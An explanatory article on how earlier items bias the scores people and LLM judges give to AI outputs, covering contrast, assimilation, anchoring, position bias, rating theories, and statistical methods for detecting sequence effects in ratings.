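# Contrast effects in rating AI outputs: how earlier items change the score of the next one

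## What a contrast effect is and where it can enter AI evaluation

A contrast effect is a rating distortion in which a rater scores an item lower after good items and higher after poor ones. For example, a person grading chatbot answers from 0 to 100 might give a sound but plain explanation of compound interest a 56 right after a superb answer to a different question. The same person would have given the same explanation a 64 if a garbled answer had come first.

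In this example, the explanation of compound interest is the *target item*, the one whose score we are examining. The superb or garbled answer is a *context item*, which the rater sees before the target or beside it. The effect matters for AI because developers use long runs of such ratings to compare and train language models. Some raters are people, and others are *LLM judges*, language models that score or compare outputs.

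### Contrast, assimilation, anchoring and position bias

An *assimilation effect* is the opposite of contrast. The rater pulls the target's score toward the quality or score of the items before it, so the plain explanation would score higher after a superb answer. A *sequence effect* is any influence of earlier items on a later score, in either direction. *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects* (Bless and Schwarz, 2010) gives everyday examples of contrast and assimilation. A television show full of attractive actors lowers a viewer's opinion of their own partner's looks (contrast), while thinking about a happy part of one's life raises satisfaction with life as a whole (assimilation). Both terms describe only the direction of the effect. Rival theories attribute it to a shifted standard of comparison or to a changed impression of the item itself.

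The direction of the effect can change within a single experiment. Sherif, Taub and Hovland (1958), in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, had six students lift weights of 55 to 141 grams and sort them into six categories, from lightest to heaviest. In later sessions, the students first lifted a reference weight, which the experimenter told them to call a 6. When the reference was 141 grams, equal to the heaviest weight in the series, their judgements of the series moved toward the heavy end, closer to the reference. When the reference was much heavier, up to 347 grams, their judgements moved toward the light end. The sample was small, and people rating chatbot answers usually aren't told what score the previous answer should get. Still, the result suggests that a study reporting contrast and a study reporting assimilation may not contradict each other.

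*Anchoring* is a pull toward a number or verdict that the rater has just seen or given. In the standard example, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. The estimates were 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Only an irrelevant number preceded the question, not a good or bad item. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), who retell this example in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, ran a similar test on LLM judges. They told the judge that a text was a revision and added a random "prior score" below 4 on a scale of 0 to 5. Seven of eight models then scored the same text lower than they did without the note, by 0.03 to 0.71 points. In an ordinary run of ratings, anchoring is hard to tell from assimilation because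 a good previous answer has usually also received a high score.

*Position bias* is a preference for an item because of its place in a list or pair, regardless of the quality of the others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three models on 1,120 pairs of answers, presenting each pair in both orders. The best model's two verdicts differed in 25% of pairs, and the worst model's in 76%. Some of these mismatches may reflect plain inconsistency rather than position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) therefore also measured position bias directly, as how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half when every pair appeared in both orders. Across 21 judges on MT-Bench, a common set of comparisons with expert human verdicts, this difference ranged from 0.002 to 0.192.

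A thought experiment can distinguish contrast, assimilation, position bias and anchoring. If the target answer and its position stay the same but a better answer comes before it, the target's score falls under contrast, rises under assimilation, and doesn't change under pure position bias. To detect anchoring, we would also keep the previous answer the same and change only the number attached to it.

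### A one-line model

One equation is enough for most of the arithmetic on this subject:

score = quality + b × (quality of previous item − average quality)

Quality here means the score the same rater would give the item without influence from its neighbours. The *lag coefficient*, b, is how much a score changes when the previous item is one unit higher in quality. A negative b means contrast and a positive b means assimilation.

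Suppose b is −0.1 and the average quality is 50. An output of quality 60 scores 60 − 0.1 × 40 = 56 if it follows one of quality 90, and 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 64 if it follows one of quality 10. With b = +0.1, the scores would be 64 and 56 instead. Shifts of this size can reverse a ranking. With b = −0.1, an output of quality 58 scores 62 after one of quality 10, which is higher than the 56 given to the output of quality 60 after one of quality 90.

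Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, fitted a similar equation to crowd workers' ratings, using the previous score in place of the previous quality. In that version, an item also affects the score two places later, because it changes the score in between, but at b = −0.1 only a hundredth of the original difference remains. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) applies the same idea to accept-or-reject verdicts, so that accepting one item adds a positive or negative constant to the log-odds of accepting the next. All these models are simplifications, and the results for lifted weights suggest that b may even change sign as the gap between items grows.

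### How people and models rate AI outputs

In *pointwise rating*, each output gets its own score. For example, a translation rater sees a source text with one translation and moves a slider to score it. In the translation data that Mathur and colleagues analysed, a single task held 100 of these items in a row, so a worker's memory of earlier translations could affect the score of a later one. An LLM judge that receives each item in a fresh prompt has no memory of earlier items, but an earlier score can still influence it if the surrounding software passes that score along. This can happen when a system sends a draft back for revision and then has it judged again.

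In *pairwise comparison* the rater says which of two outputs for the same prompt is better. On the public website Chatbot Arena, for example, a visitor writes a prompt, reads two anonymous answers side by side and presses one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. An earlier pair can change how good the next two answers seem, but a shift that affects both equally cancels out. If a very good previous pair makes each answer seem four points worse, answers that would have seemed worth 60 and 50 seem worth 56 and 46, and the gap is still ten.

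A contrast effect within the pair can still change which answer wins. Suppose the visitor reads an answer worth 80 and then one worth 82. With b = −0.1 and an average of 50, the second answer scores 82 − 0.1 × (80 − 50) = 79, so it loses to the first even though it is better.

Voters who choose "both are bad" are comparing the answers with a standard in their heads. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models this standard as a threshold that the better answer must meet to keep the voter from rejecting both. The threshold can rise without changing which answer wins. In 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. Standards drifted slowly over months, but seeing a strong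 pair of models in one comparison did not make a voter's next verdict harsher, so the data show no contrast effect from one vote to the next.

Other interfaces put several outputs on one screen, where raters may rank them or score each one. Because raters can look back and revise, an output can affect the scores of those before it as well as those after it. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored up to four translations of a document side by side. A translation scored on average about half a point lower out of 100 when a stronger one was on the same screen, which is a very small contrast effect. But with three translations on a screen instead of one, the time per segment fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and different raters' scores for the same translation were closer together. Raters can also learn from the other items what a good output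 looks like, and a design that removes those items loses that information.

The last format, *in-context batching*, is used only with LLM judges. A developer puts many items into one prompt and asks the judge for a verdict on each, mostly to save money, because the instructions then appear only once. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) used batches of 25. When the model writes its twelfth verdict in such a batch, its context contains all 25 texts and its first eleven verdicts. Earlier items can therefore affect a verdict through both their text and their own verdicts. Later items can also affect it through their text, because the whole list comes before the first verdict.

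In one of their cases, a school student correctly answered a question about an organism's range of tolerance. A small model, Qwen3-4B, graded the answer "correct" when it was the only item, "partial" in two random batches and "correct" in a third. The *flip rate* is the share of items whose decision changes when only the context items or their order change. For five small models, it was 11 to 22% on two tasks, grading student answers and flagging harmful comments. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items, which also should make no difference, changed 4 to 8% of decisions.

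A flip rate doesn't show which way verdicts changed, so it cannot by itself show contrast. Li and Ding, who do report a direction, gave three LLM judges the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in one prompt. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. Contrast would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to alternate verdicts.

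### From ratings to a trained model

Ratings are used both to rank models on leaderboards and to train them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic training procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data, which record the output a rater preferred, and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which outputs people or machines will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly.

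The best-known early example of training on human preferences is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Contractors ranked several outputs for each prompt, and the reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a method that instead trains on ratings of single outputs, such as "good", "okay" and "bad". Training on preferences is now one part of a longer process, and LLM judges supply some of the preferences, though leading laboratories still value human ones highly. An error in a label can affect later stages of training, depending on how the developers order and group the outputs. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a person's preferences among the field's open questions.

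### One item or a whole system

Whether a sequence effect is a problem depends on what the score is for. A developer may need an accurate score for one output or an accurate average for a system over many outputs, and the same ratings can be wrong for individual outputs but still give an accurate average.

In the one-line model, a single score is off whenever b differs from zero and the previous item was not exactly average. But if the order is random, the items that precede a system's outputs are on average neither better nor worse than the rest, so the bracket in the equation averages to zero and the system's mean score comes out right given enough items. Mathur and colleagues likewise expect little harm to rankings of translation systems, but they warn that the scores of individual translations remain biased, which is a problem for anyone who trains an automatic metric on them.

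Adding more raters does not necessarily correct an individual item's score. If ten people all rate the output worth 60 right after the one worth 90, all ten give it 56, and their average is also 56. The crowdsourced datasets in that study had this weakness, because every worker on a given task saw the items in the same order.

In Xie and Alanwar's study of batched grading, 11 to 22% of decisions changed with the batch, but agreement with human labels stayed almost the same. AUROC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, was between 0.033 lower and 0.010 higher than with one-at-a-time grading. A developer who checked only AUROC would probably have approved the batches.

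Averaging scores does not always remove the contrast effect, however. If one system's outputs always follow those of a strong rival that averages 70, then with b = −0.1 and an overall average of 50, the system loses an average of two points per item. A larger sample does not reduce this loss.

Even when items appear in random order, context can shrink the measured gap between them if the verdicts are yes-or-no. Suppose a judge would accept one proposal 88% of the time and another 50% of the time without context. Suppose also that context raises or lowers the log-odds of each by one, equally often. The first proposal's acceptance rate becomes 95% or 73%, which averages 84%. The second's becomes 73% or 27%, which still averages 50%. The gap shrinks from 38 points to 34 because, near 100%, an increase in log-odds raises the acceptance rate less than an equal decrease lowers it. Li and Ding show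 that the best single item can still be found despite this compression, provided that the items differ enough in quality. When two groups of items are compared, however, the compression can produce a wrong conclusion, and more evaluations then make that conclusion look more certain.

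## Why earlier items move a score, and how data can show it

The lag coefficient b measures how far a score moves after a good or a poor item, but it doesn't explain why. How to prevent the movement depends on its cause. If raters compare each answer with the average of all earlier answers, the one just before it needs no special attention. If they compare it with the last similar answer, a developer should keep similar answers apart. If they hold back top scores early on in case something better follows, showing them very good and very bad examples in advance should help. Psychologists and economists have proposed at least six explanations, and each implies a prediction that data could contradict.

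### Comparison with everything seen so far

The psychologist Harry Helson proposed *adaptation-level theory* in 1947. As *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) describes it, a rater combines all relevant items, past and present, into a weighted average called the adaptation level. An item at that level seems average, and the rater judges every other item by its distance from that level. Good items raise the level, so the next item seems worse, which is a contrast effect.

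The pool also includes experience from before the task. In 1963, Rethlingshafer and Hinckley asked people at what age an adult is neither young nor old. Children of about ten put it at 36 on average, college students at 41 and people in their seventies at 49. A rater who is used to strong chatbots may likewise start with a higher adaptation level than a newcomer.

If only the adaptation level matters, as in Helson's theory, two contexts with the same average should have the same effect. For example, one rater might see an answer of quality 60 among answers of quality 20, 45, 55 and 100, while another sees it among answers of quality 20, 30, 70 and 100. The other four answers average 55 in both cases, so the target should get the same score, even though it is better than three of them in the first context and only two in the second.

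Birnbaum and Rouvere ran a test of this kind with lists of 22 salaries. People found $46,000 more satisfying in a list where it ranked 14th from the bottom than in one where it ranked 9th, even though the first list had a slightly higher average salary. The average alone therefore can't explain their ratings.

*Range-frequency theory*, from the psychologist Allen Parducci, adds rank. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes each judgement as a compromise between two numbers. The range value is the item's position between the worst and the best item, and the rank value (Parducci's "frequency" value) is the share of the other items that it beats:

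range value = (item − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

rank value = (rank − 1) / (n − 1)

judgement = w × rank value + (1 − w) × range value

Here n is the number of items, including the target, and the worst item has rank 1. The weight w is typically about 0.5, so the judgement is roughly the plain average of the two values.

A target of 60 among items of 20, 30, 40 and 100 is halfway between the lowest and highest items, so its range value is 0.5. It ranks fourth from the bottom of the five, so its rank value is 3/4 = 0.75. Averaging the two gives a judgement of 0.625. If the other items are 20, 80, 90 and 100 instead, the range value is still 0.5, but the target ranks second from the bottom. Its rank value is then 1/4 = 0.25, and the judgement drops to 0.375. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score falls from 62.5 to 37.5.

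The range also affects the judgement. If the best item in the first group had a value of 70 instead of 100, the target's range value would have been 40/50 = 0.8 and its judgement 0.775. So one outstanding answer can lower a decent answer's score without changing its rank.

These shifts are so large because the example assumes a rater with no prior standards. Real raters have some. In the salary experiment, many people with high incomes gave every salary on the list the lowest rating. Birnbaum and Rouvere handle this by estimating an "effective context", which mixes the listed salaries with those a person already has in mind. That makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because a researcher can't directly observe which salaries a person has in mind.

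The formula also implies that a developer who has each system's outputs rated in a separate batch could see about half of the real difference between the systems, even if both batches have the same best and worst items. The rank values in any group average 0.5, however good the group is, so only the range values can reflect a difference between groups. In the example, the five items average 50 in the first group and 70 in the second, a gap of a quarter of the range, but the average judgements are 0.44 and 0.56, a gap of an eighth.

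Range-frequency theory predicts that an item's rank affects its rating even when the average and the endpoints are fixed, and that moving an endpoint affects the rating even when the ranks stay the same. Both predictions held in Birnbaum and Rouvere's experiments. But neither range nor rank depends on the order in which the items appear. If the item just before the target has more influence than an equally good one ten places earlier, the theory needs an extra assumption, for example that recent items count for more in the rater's mental context.

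### What the rater looks for and remembers

Helson's and Parducci's theories explain contrast more easily than assimilation. In *Comparison processes in social judgment* (2003), the psychologist Thomas Mussweiler set out to explain both. He proposed that a rater who compares a target with a standard first checks either whether the two are similar or whether they differ. The check brings to mind facts about the target that support the similarity or difference being checked, and the rater then bases the score on those facts.

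Suppose a rater reads a chatbot answer that is accurate, well ordered and full of examples, then one that is accurate and well ordered but has no examples. If the rater looks for similarities, they notice that the second answer is also accurate and well ordered, and score it higher (assimilation). If they look for differences, they notice that it has no examples, and score it lower (contrast).

In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, Haar (2004) describes taking final oral exams one after another with two friends, in an order they could choose. They never worked out whether the strongest candidate would make the other two look better or worse, so they tried both orders, with mixed results.

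A researcher can test Mussweiler's account by changing whether raters look for similarities or differences. Haar did this with an apparently unrelated task, then had people grade two students in a row. The task affected the direction of the effect, as the account requires, and assimilation was stronger than contrast overall. Without such a manipulation, the account is hard to refute, because a researcher can attribute any assimilation to a focus on similarities after seeing the result.

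The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer start from memory instead. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2020), in *Memory, Attention, and Choice*, give the example of a thirsty traveller who sees a bottle of water in an airport shop. A first-time flier remembers prices in town and finds the water shockingly expensive. A frequent flier remembers other airports and finds the price normal. In their model, the present case brings similar past cases to mind, and the average of those cases, weighted by similarity, becomes the *norm*. Applied to quality, the model gives:

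judged quality = norm + s × (quality − norm)

The factor s measures how much attention the gap between the item and the norm attracts, and s increases as the gap widens. The judgement falls between the norm and the item's real quality when s is below one, which is called assimilation, and overshoots the real quality in the direction away from the norm when s is above one, which is called contrast.

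For example, if an item has quality 60, the norm is 55 and s is 0.4, the judged quality is 55 + 0.4 × 5 = 57, which is closer to the norm than the item's actual quality. If the norm is 90 and s is 1.2, the judged quality is 90 − 1.2 × 30 = 54, which is further from the norm. These values of s are only illustrative, but the pattern matches what Sherif and colleagues found with lifted weights. The model would be wrong if small gaps produced contrast and large gaps produced assimilation.

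Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, apply a version of this model to interviews for study grants and consulting jobs. They treat closeness in time as a form of similarity, so the last candidate usually has a large weight in the norm. They leave out the pull toward the norm, arguing that interviewers are trying to tell candidates apart, so their main version predicts only contrast.

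Its most distinctive prediction comes from making each memory's weight depend on the others. The weight of each remembered candidate is its similarity to the present one, divided by the total similarity of all remembered candidates. Suppose an interviewer remembers two candidates, the last with a similarity of 3 and the one before with a similarity of 1. Their weights are 75% and 25%. If the earlier candidate also had a similarity of 3, the last candidate's weight would drop to 50%, although nothing about the last candidate had changed.

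Radbruch and Schiprowski found this drop in the grant interviews. They also found that, after the same amount of time, an earlier candidate mattered less if another interview had taken place in between. A simple theory of fading memory predicts neither pattern. If raters of chatbot answers remember in the same way, an excellent answer should lower the score of a later answer more when both respond to the same prompt than when the prompts are unrelated.

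Bordalo and colleagues also predict that contrast should be weaker in people with more varied experience. Someone who has seen many high prices will recall them when they see another, so the norm will be closer to the new price. By the same logic, a rater who has seen outputs from many different systems should react less to a single excellent one.

### Expectations about the items still to come

A rater may also score an item with later items in mind. Suppose a professor gives the first student in a series of oral exams an A. If the next student is much better, the professor can only give another A, so two very different performances get the same grade. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, argue that judges dislike such inconsistencies and so avoid the top and bottom of the scale at the start of a series, when they do not yet know how to match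 performances to grades. Unkelbach and Memmert call learning this match *calibration*.

As a result, good items score lower near the start of a series than near the end, and poor items score higher. This is a position bias, but a careless analyst can mistake it for a contrast effect. For example, if a series opens with two excellent answers, the judge may score both cautiously, and the analyst may wrongly attribute the second answer's low score to the quality of the first.

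Other theories can explain caution at the start. A football referee may compare the first foul of a match with the worst fouls of a whole career, but later fouls only with those in the match. A severe foul would then seem less severe early on. This explanation depends on fouls the referee remembers, whereas the calibration account depends on fouls the referee expects.

The two accounts make different predictions about a judge who scores a single item. If the calibration account is right, merely expecting more items should make the judge avoid extreme grades. In *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, 41 judges scored the same gymnastics performance, and 57% of those who expected no others gave it an extreme grade, compared with 25% of those who expected a series. Knowing the best and worst performances in advance should also make judges less cautious. Fasold,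 Memmert and Unkelbach (2015) found this effect among handball coaches in *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations*.

The *gambler's fallacy* is the belief that a run of similar random outcomes is less likely than it really is. Many people think a fair coin is more likely to give heads, tails, heads, tails, heads than four heads and then tails, though both sequences are equally likely. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) applies this idea to asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. A loan officer who has just approved an application expects the next one to be weaker before opening the file. In a clear case this expectation makes little difference, but in a borderline case it can decide the outcome.

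The verdicts then alternate too often, as they would under contrast. Under the gambler's fallacy, the officer forms an expectation before seeing the next file, whereas under contrast the officer compares the two files after seeing both. The officer's decisions alone aren't enough to tell which happened, so Chen and colleagues look at longer runs of decisions. The table shows how likely an acceptance should be after each pair of earlier decisions, compared with after two rejections.

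| Last two decisions, older one first | Gambler's fallacy | Contrast with the last item only | A quota on acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, accept | Much lower | Lower | Much lower |
| Reject, accept | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Accept, reject | Slightly lower | The same | Lower |

Under a quota, only the number of earlier acceptances matters, not which of the two decisions was the acceptance. This test identifies quotas well but is less good at separating the gambler's fallacy from contrast. A rater who compares the current item with the last two, and gives the more recent one more weight, would produce the same pattern as the gambler's fallacy.

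The quality of the previous item can also help distinguish contrast from the gambler's fallacy. In the simplest version of the gambler's fallacy, only the previous verdict matters, so an outstanding application and one that barely passed have the same effect on the next decision. Under contrast, the outstanding one should lower the next applicant's chances more. Chen and colleagues found no such difference among the asylum judges and loan officers, but they note that their measures of quality may have been too rough to detect one. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that the previous candidate's quality mattered beyond the verdict, and found no sign that two acceptances in a row had a stronger effect than one. The gambler's fallacy is therefore a less likely explanation for their interviewers than for the judges and loan officers. A more direct test would be to ask raters how good they expect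 the next item to be before they see it.

### Estimating the effect from a series of scores

Whatever the cause, researchers need to establish that a sequence effect exists and in which direction it runs. The usual tool is a *lag regression*, which estimates how the current score varies with the previous item among current items of equal quality:

score = constant + b × quality of previous item + c × quality of current item + error

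It is hard to find a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same rater in the same series. In Radbruch and Schiprowski's data, three people independently assessed each grant applicant, and each of them had seen a different set of other applicants. The researchers measured an applicant's quality by averaging the two assessments that did not come from the interviewer they were studying.

Such measures are noisy. The correlation between an interviewer's rating and the average of the other two was only 0.36 for the grants and 0.25 for the consulting jobs. Noise makes b look closer to zero than it is. If half of the variation in measured quality is noise, a true b of −0.1 appears as −0.05. But if the order is random, c shrinks in the same proportion, from 1 to 0.5, so the ratio of b to c is still −0.1. It therefore helps to report the previous item's influence relative to that of the current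 item's quality, as Radbruch and Schiprowski do.

An independent measure of quality is easier to get when the judge is an LLM. The developer can have the same judge score each output several times, each time in a fresh prompt with no other outputs, and average the scores. The average measures quality by the judge's own standards, as the one-line model requires, even if those standards are poor.

Many datasets contain only one rater's scores, and in these the previous score is an imperfect substitute for the previous item's quality. It does show what this rater thought of the item, while an independent measure shows only what others thought. But it also partly reflects the item before that one, and it may itself act as an anchor. If raters can revise their scores, the current item may also have changed the previous score. The grant interviewers, for example, finalised their ratings only after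 seeing all twelve candidates.

A single b can also hide effects that cancel out. If raters pull an item's score toward a slightly better predecessor but push it away from a much better one, as in the model of Bordalo and colleagues, the average effect may be close to zero. Estimating b separately for small and large quality gaps would show both effects.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the regression estimates how much the probability of acceptance changes when the previous verdict was an acceptance. Chen and colleagues convert this number into the share of decisions that the sequence effect reverses:

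share reversed = −2 × b × a × (1 − a)

Here b is negative and a is the overall acceptance rate. With b = −0.1, the effect reverses 5% of decisions if the rater accepts half of the items, and 1.8% if the rater accepts one in ten.

### Lenient raters and subtracted averages

Differences in leniency between raters can look like assimilation. Suppose that half of the raters add ten points to every score, the other half subtract ten, and earlier items influence none of them. After a high score, the next score will still tend to be high, because the rater is probably lenient.

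If the quality of the items has a standard deviation of 20, its variance is 400. If rater leniency adds a variance of 100, the false correlation between one score and the next is 100/500 = 0.2. Controlling for the current item's quality does not remove this correlation, because a rater's leniency does not depend on the item.

Differences in leniency between raters can even make a real contrast effect look like assimilation. If the same raters also have a true b of −0.1, the estimate from previous scores is about +0.12. The estimate is −0.1 when the predictor is the previous item's independently measured quality, because in a random order lenient raters are no more likely than strict ones to have just seen a good item.

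The obvious remedy, subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores, creates a false contrast effect in a short series. Giving each rater a separate constant in the regression has much the same effect. Suppose a rater gives three scores and one is 20 points above the rater's average. The other two must then be below that average by a total of 20 points, whatever the rater thought of the items.

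The general result holds because the differences between a rater's T scores and their average always add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is also zero. This variance is the sum of T variances and T(T − 1) covariances between different scores. In a random series all the covariances have the same expected value, so each must equal the variance times −1/(T − 1). The expected correlation between one score and the next is therefore −1/(T − 1), even if the rater ignores all earlier items. For ten scores it is −0.11, about as large as the real effect in the examples above. For three scores, the number of interviews a consultant in Radbruch and Schiprowski's data typically held in a day, it is −0.5.

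The error shrinks in longer series but can still be larger than the effect under study. Each judge in Chen and colleagues' asylum data made at least 100 decisions, and with 100 decisions the error is −0.01. They estimate that, across all asylum judges, the chance of approval drops by 0.5 percentage points after an approval, which is an effect of −0.005.

Chen and colleagues therefore control for leniency in their main analysis instead of subtracting averages. They use the judge's approval rate in all other cases and the number of approvals among the judge's previous five decisions. Neither number includes the current decision, so that decision can't create a negative correlation with them. The count of recent approvals also helps capture slow changes in leniency, for example with mood. But an average of only a few decisions is a poor measure of leniency, so some false assimilation may remain.

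### What random order repairs

When items are in random order, the quality of one is unrelated to the quality of the next. Real series are often not random. A conflict abroad can bring a run of similar asylum cases, and gymnastics coaches often send out their best athlete last. Neighbouring items are then similar in quality, and their scores would be similar even if the judge considered each one alone. As Chen and colleagues point out, this similarity usually makes contrast harder to find, so a negative b in such data is more convincing than a positive one. They also control for the recent approval rates of other judges in the same court, who hear cases from the same pool.

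Random order does not remove the false assimilation that comes from leniency, because a lenient rater is lenient in any order. A similar problem also remains when raters see a small, fixed set of items, because an item can't follow itself. Suppose every rater sees answers worth 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 in random order. The answer after the 100 is worth 37.5 on average, while the answer after the 20 is worth 57.5. The average worth of the next answer therefore falls by 20 points when the worth of the previous one rises by 80, a slope of −0.25, or −1/(T − 1) again. A rater who ignores context completely would produce the same slope.

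Controlling for the current answer's quality solves this problem if the measure of quality is perfect, but a noisy measure leaves part of the false contrast. Radbruch and Schiprowski therefore also control for the average quality of the other grant applicants the interviewer saw.

Another safeguard is to shuffle the recorded series many times and estimate b each time, as they also did. Shuffling keeps the same items and scores, and therefore the same built-in negative correlation, but removes any link to the real order. An estimate from the real order is evidence of a sequence effect only if it lies outside the range of the shuffled estimates. For ten scores with the rater's average subtracted, that range is centred near −0.11, not zero.

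The next item provides a further check, because it should not affect the current score if raters can't revise their scores after seeing it. If its quality does appear to matter, either the order was not random, the correction for a small set of items failed, or raters went back and changed their scores. In the grant interviews, later candidates did affect scores, which suggests that interviewers revised their ratings. But the candidate just before had a much larger effect than the one just after, and revision toward the overall average can't explain that difference.

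Randomizing the order also leaves the errors in individual scores in place. Correcting them requires a further step, such as applying the algorithm Wang and Pananjady developed for scores given in sequence.

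## Laboratory experiments with a good or poor item placed first

Many of the statistical problems with recorded series disappear when a researcher chooses what the rater sees first. Suppose two randomly formed groups score the same chatbot answer, one after good answers and the other after poor ones. Lenient raters are equally likely to be in either group, and the researcher doesn't have to measure the answer's quality, because it is the same for both groups. If the groups' average scores differ by more than chance would explain, the earlier answers caused the difference.

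Experiments with controlled or random orders have found both contrast and assimilation. Much of the disagreement seems to arise because the previous item tends to push the next score away, while the rating given to that item tends to pull the next score closer.

### Loudness and tilt

Psychologists first studied sequence effects with simple stimuli that they could measure with instruments. In a 1968 experiment by Holland and Lockhead, listeners judged the loudness of a series of sounds. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2018) reports that the judgements shifted toward the loudness of the sound just before, but away from that of the sounds two to five places back. After a loud sound, a listener would therefore tend to overrate the next sound and underrate the few after it.

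Vision researchers call the pull toward earlier items *serial dependence*. In an influential 2014 experiment, Fischer and Whitney showed people tilted patterns one at a time and asked them to reproduce each tilt. The errors leaned toward the tilts shown one or a few trials earlier. *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response* (2024) gives a common explanation, that the visual system treats the world as fairly stable. If glare from a passing car hides some trees for a moment, we can safely assume the trees are still there. A rater has no such reason to expect two unrelated chatbot answers to be similar in quality.

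The judgement of a tilt is usually pulled most strongly towards the previous tilt when the two are similar. As the difference between them grows, the pull weakens or even reverses, so that the judgement shifts away from the previous tilt, according to *Serial dependence does not build up to central tendency bias* (2026). Sherif and colleagues found much the same pattern with lifted weights.

Bliss, Sun and D'Esposito (2017), in *Serial dependence is absent at the time of perception*, varied how long people had to remember a stimulus before reporting its position. Immediate reports were shifted away from earlier stimuli. Reports shifted toward earlier stimuli only as the delay grew, and this effect peaked at six seconds, so it seems to arise in memory rather than in perception.

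Making a decision about an item also seems to affect the next judgement. In the tilt experiments in *Laws of concatenated perception* (Pascucci, Mancuso and colleagues, 2019), people's previous responses predicted their errors better than the previous stimuli did. Stimuli that required no decision mostly pushed the next judgement away from themselves. *Attractive and repulsive effects of sensory history concurrently shape visual perception* (2022) estimates both influences from the same data. People's answers shifted away from the last stimulus and, by a larger amount, toward their own last response.

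### Faces in a series

Rating a face's attractiveness is more like rating a chatbot answer than judging a pattern's tilt is, because no instrument can measure attractiveness. Researchers use the average rating from other people instead. In 1980, Kenrick and Gutierres reported a contrast effect in which people rated an average-looking woman as less attractive after seeing very attractive women.

In *A formal analysis of ratings of physical attractiveness*, Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman (1987) changed the mix of faces in a whole series. The same face received higher ratings when most of the others were less attractive, as range-frequency theory predicts. Giving some raters a scale with more categories raised the ratings, but the contrast effect was just as large. Developers should therefore not expect to remove contrast by replacing a five-point scale with a hundred-point one.

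Showing faces together can produce assimilation, the opposite of contrast. In *Context effects on the perceived physical attractiveness of faces*, Geiselman and colleagues (1984) found that raters judged an average face more attractive between two attractive faces than between two unattractive ones. Zouhar and colleagues showed several translations on one screen and found a very small contrast effect, so showing items side by side does not reliably push scores in one direction.

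Most series are mixed, and in these, consecutive faces often receive similar ratings. Kramer, Jones and Sharma (2013), in *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness*, asked 95 White students across three experiments to rate 200 faces, half of them White and half Chinese, from 1 to 10. The faces appeared in random order within each block of 100. The average correlation between one rating and the next was 0.15 to 0.21, depending on the block, which indicates assimilation.

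Differences in leniency between students can't explain this result, because Kramer and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each student. Slow drift in a student's strictness is an unlikely explanation, because it would also link ratings two or three places apart, and they found almost no such link. The false contrast that arises in short series was negligible here. When they generated random ratings for series of 100 faces, the average correlation was −0.010.

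Kramer and colleagues tested whether ratings shifted more toward the previous face when the two faces shared a race or sex. When the series mixed men and women of one race, the correlation was 0.22 after a face of the same sex and 0.11 after one of the other sex. When it mixed races within one sex, the correlation was 0.31 after a face of the same race and 0.06 after one of the other race. When race and sex changed together, the correlation was 0.38 after a face that matched on both and 0.04 after one that differed on both. They had expected contrast for the faces that differed, because an experiment on gymnastics scores had found it between athletes of different nationalities, but they found none.

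These figures probably overstate how much the category matters. The same-race figure combines White faces that followed White faces with Chinese faces that followed Chinese faces. If a student rates one race higher on average, their ratings will tend to correlate positively in the combined same-race pairs, where high ratings follow high ones and low ratings follow low ones, and negatively in the other-race pairs, where high ratings follow low ones and vice versa. This would happen even if the student ignored the previous face.

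The separate results suggest that this happened. When Kramer and colleagues analysed White-after-White and Chinese-after-Chinese pairs separately, the correlations were 0.16 to 0.22, well below the combined 0.31. A rough correction for the difference in averages raises the other-race correlation from 0.06 to about 0.2, similar to the separate same-race correlations. An analyst who compares runs of one chatbot's answers with runs that switch between chatbots would face the same problem if the chatbots differed in average quality.

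### Separating the last item from the last rating

An attractive face usually receives a high rating, so either the face or its rating could affect the rating of the next face. Pegors, Mattar and colleagues (2015) separated these two effects in *Simultaneous perceptual and response biases on sequential face attractiveness judgments* by changing the question from one face to the next. People rated the darkness of one woman's hair, then the attractiveness of the next woman's face, and so on. ScienceBlog reported that a preliminary experiment had found hair darkness to be unrelated to attractiveness.

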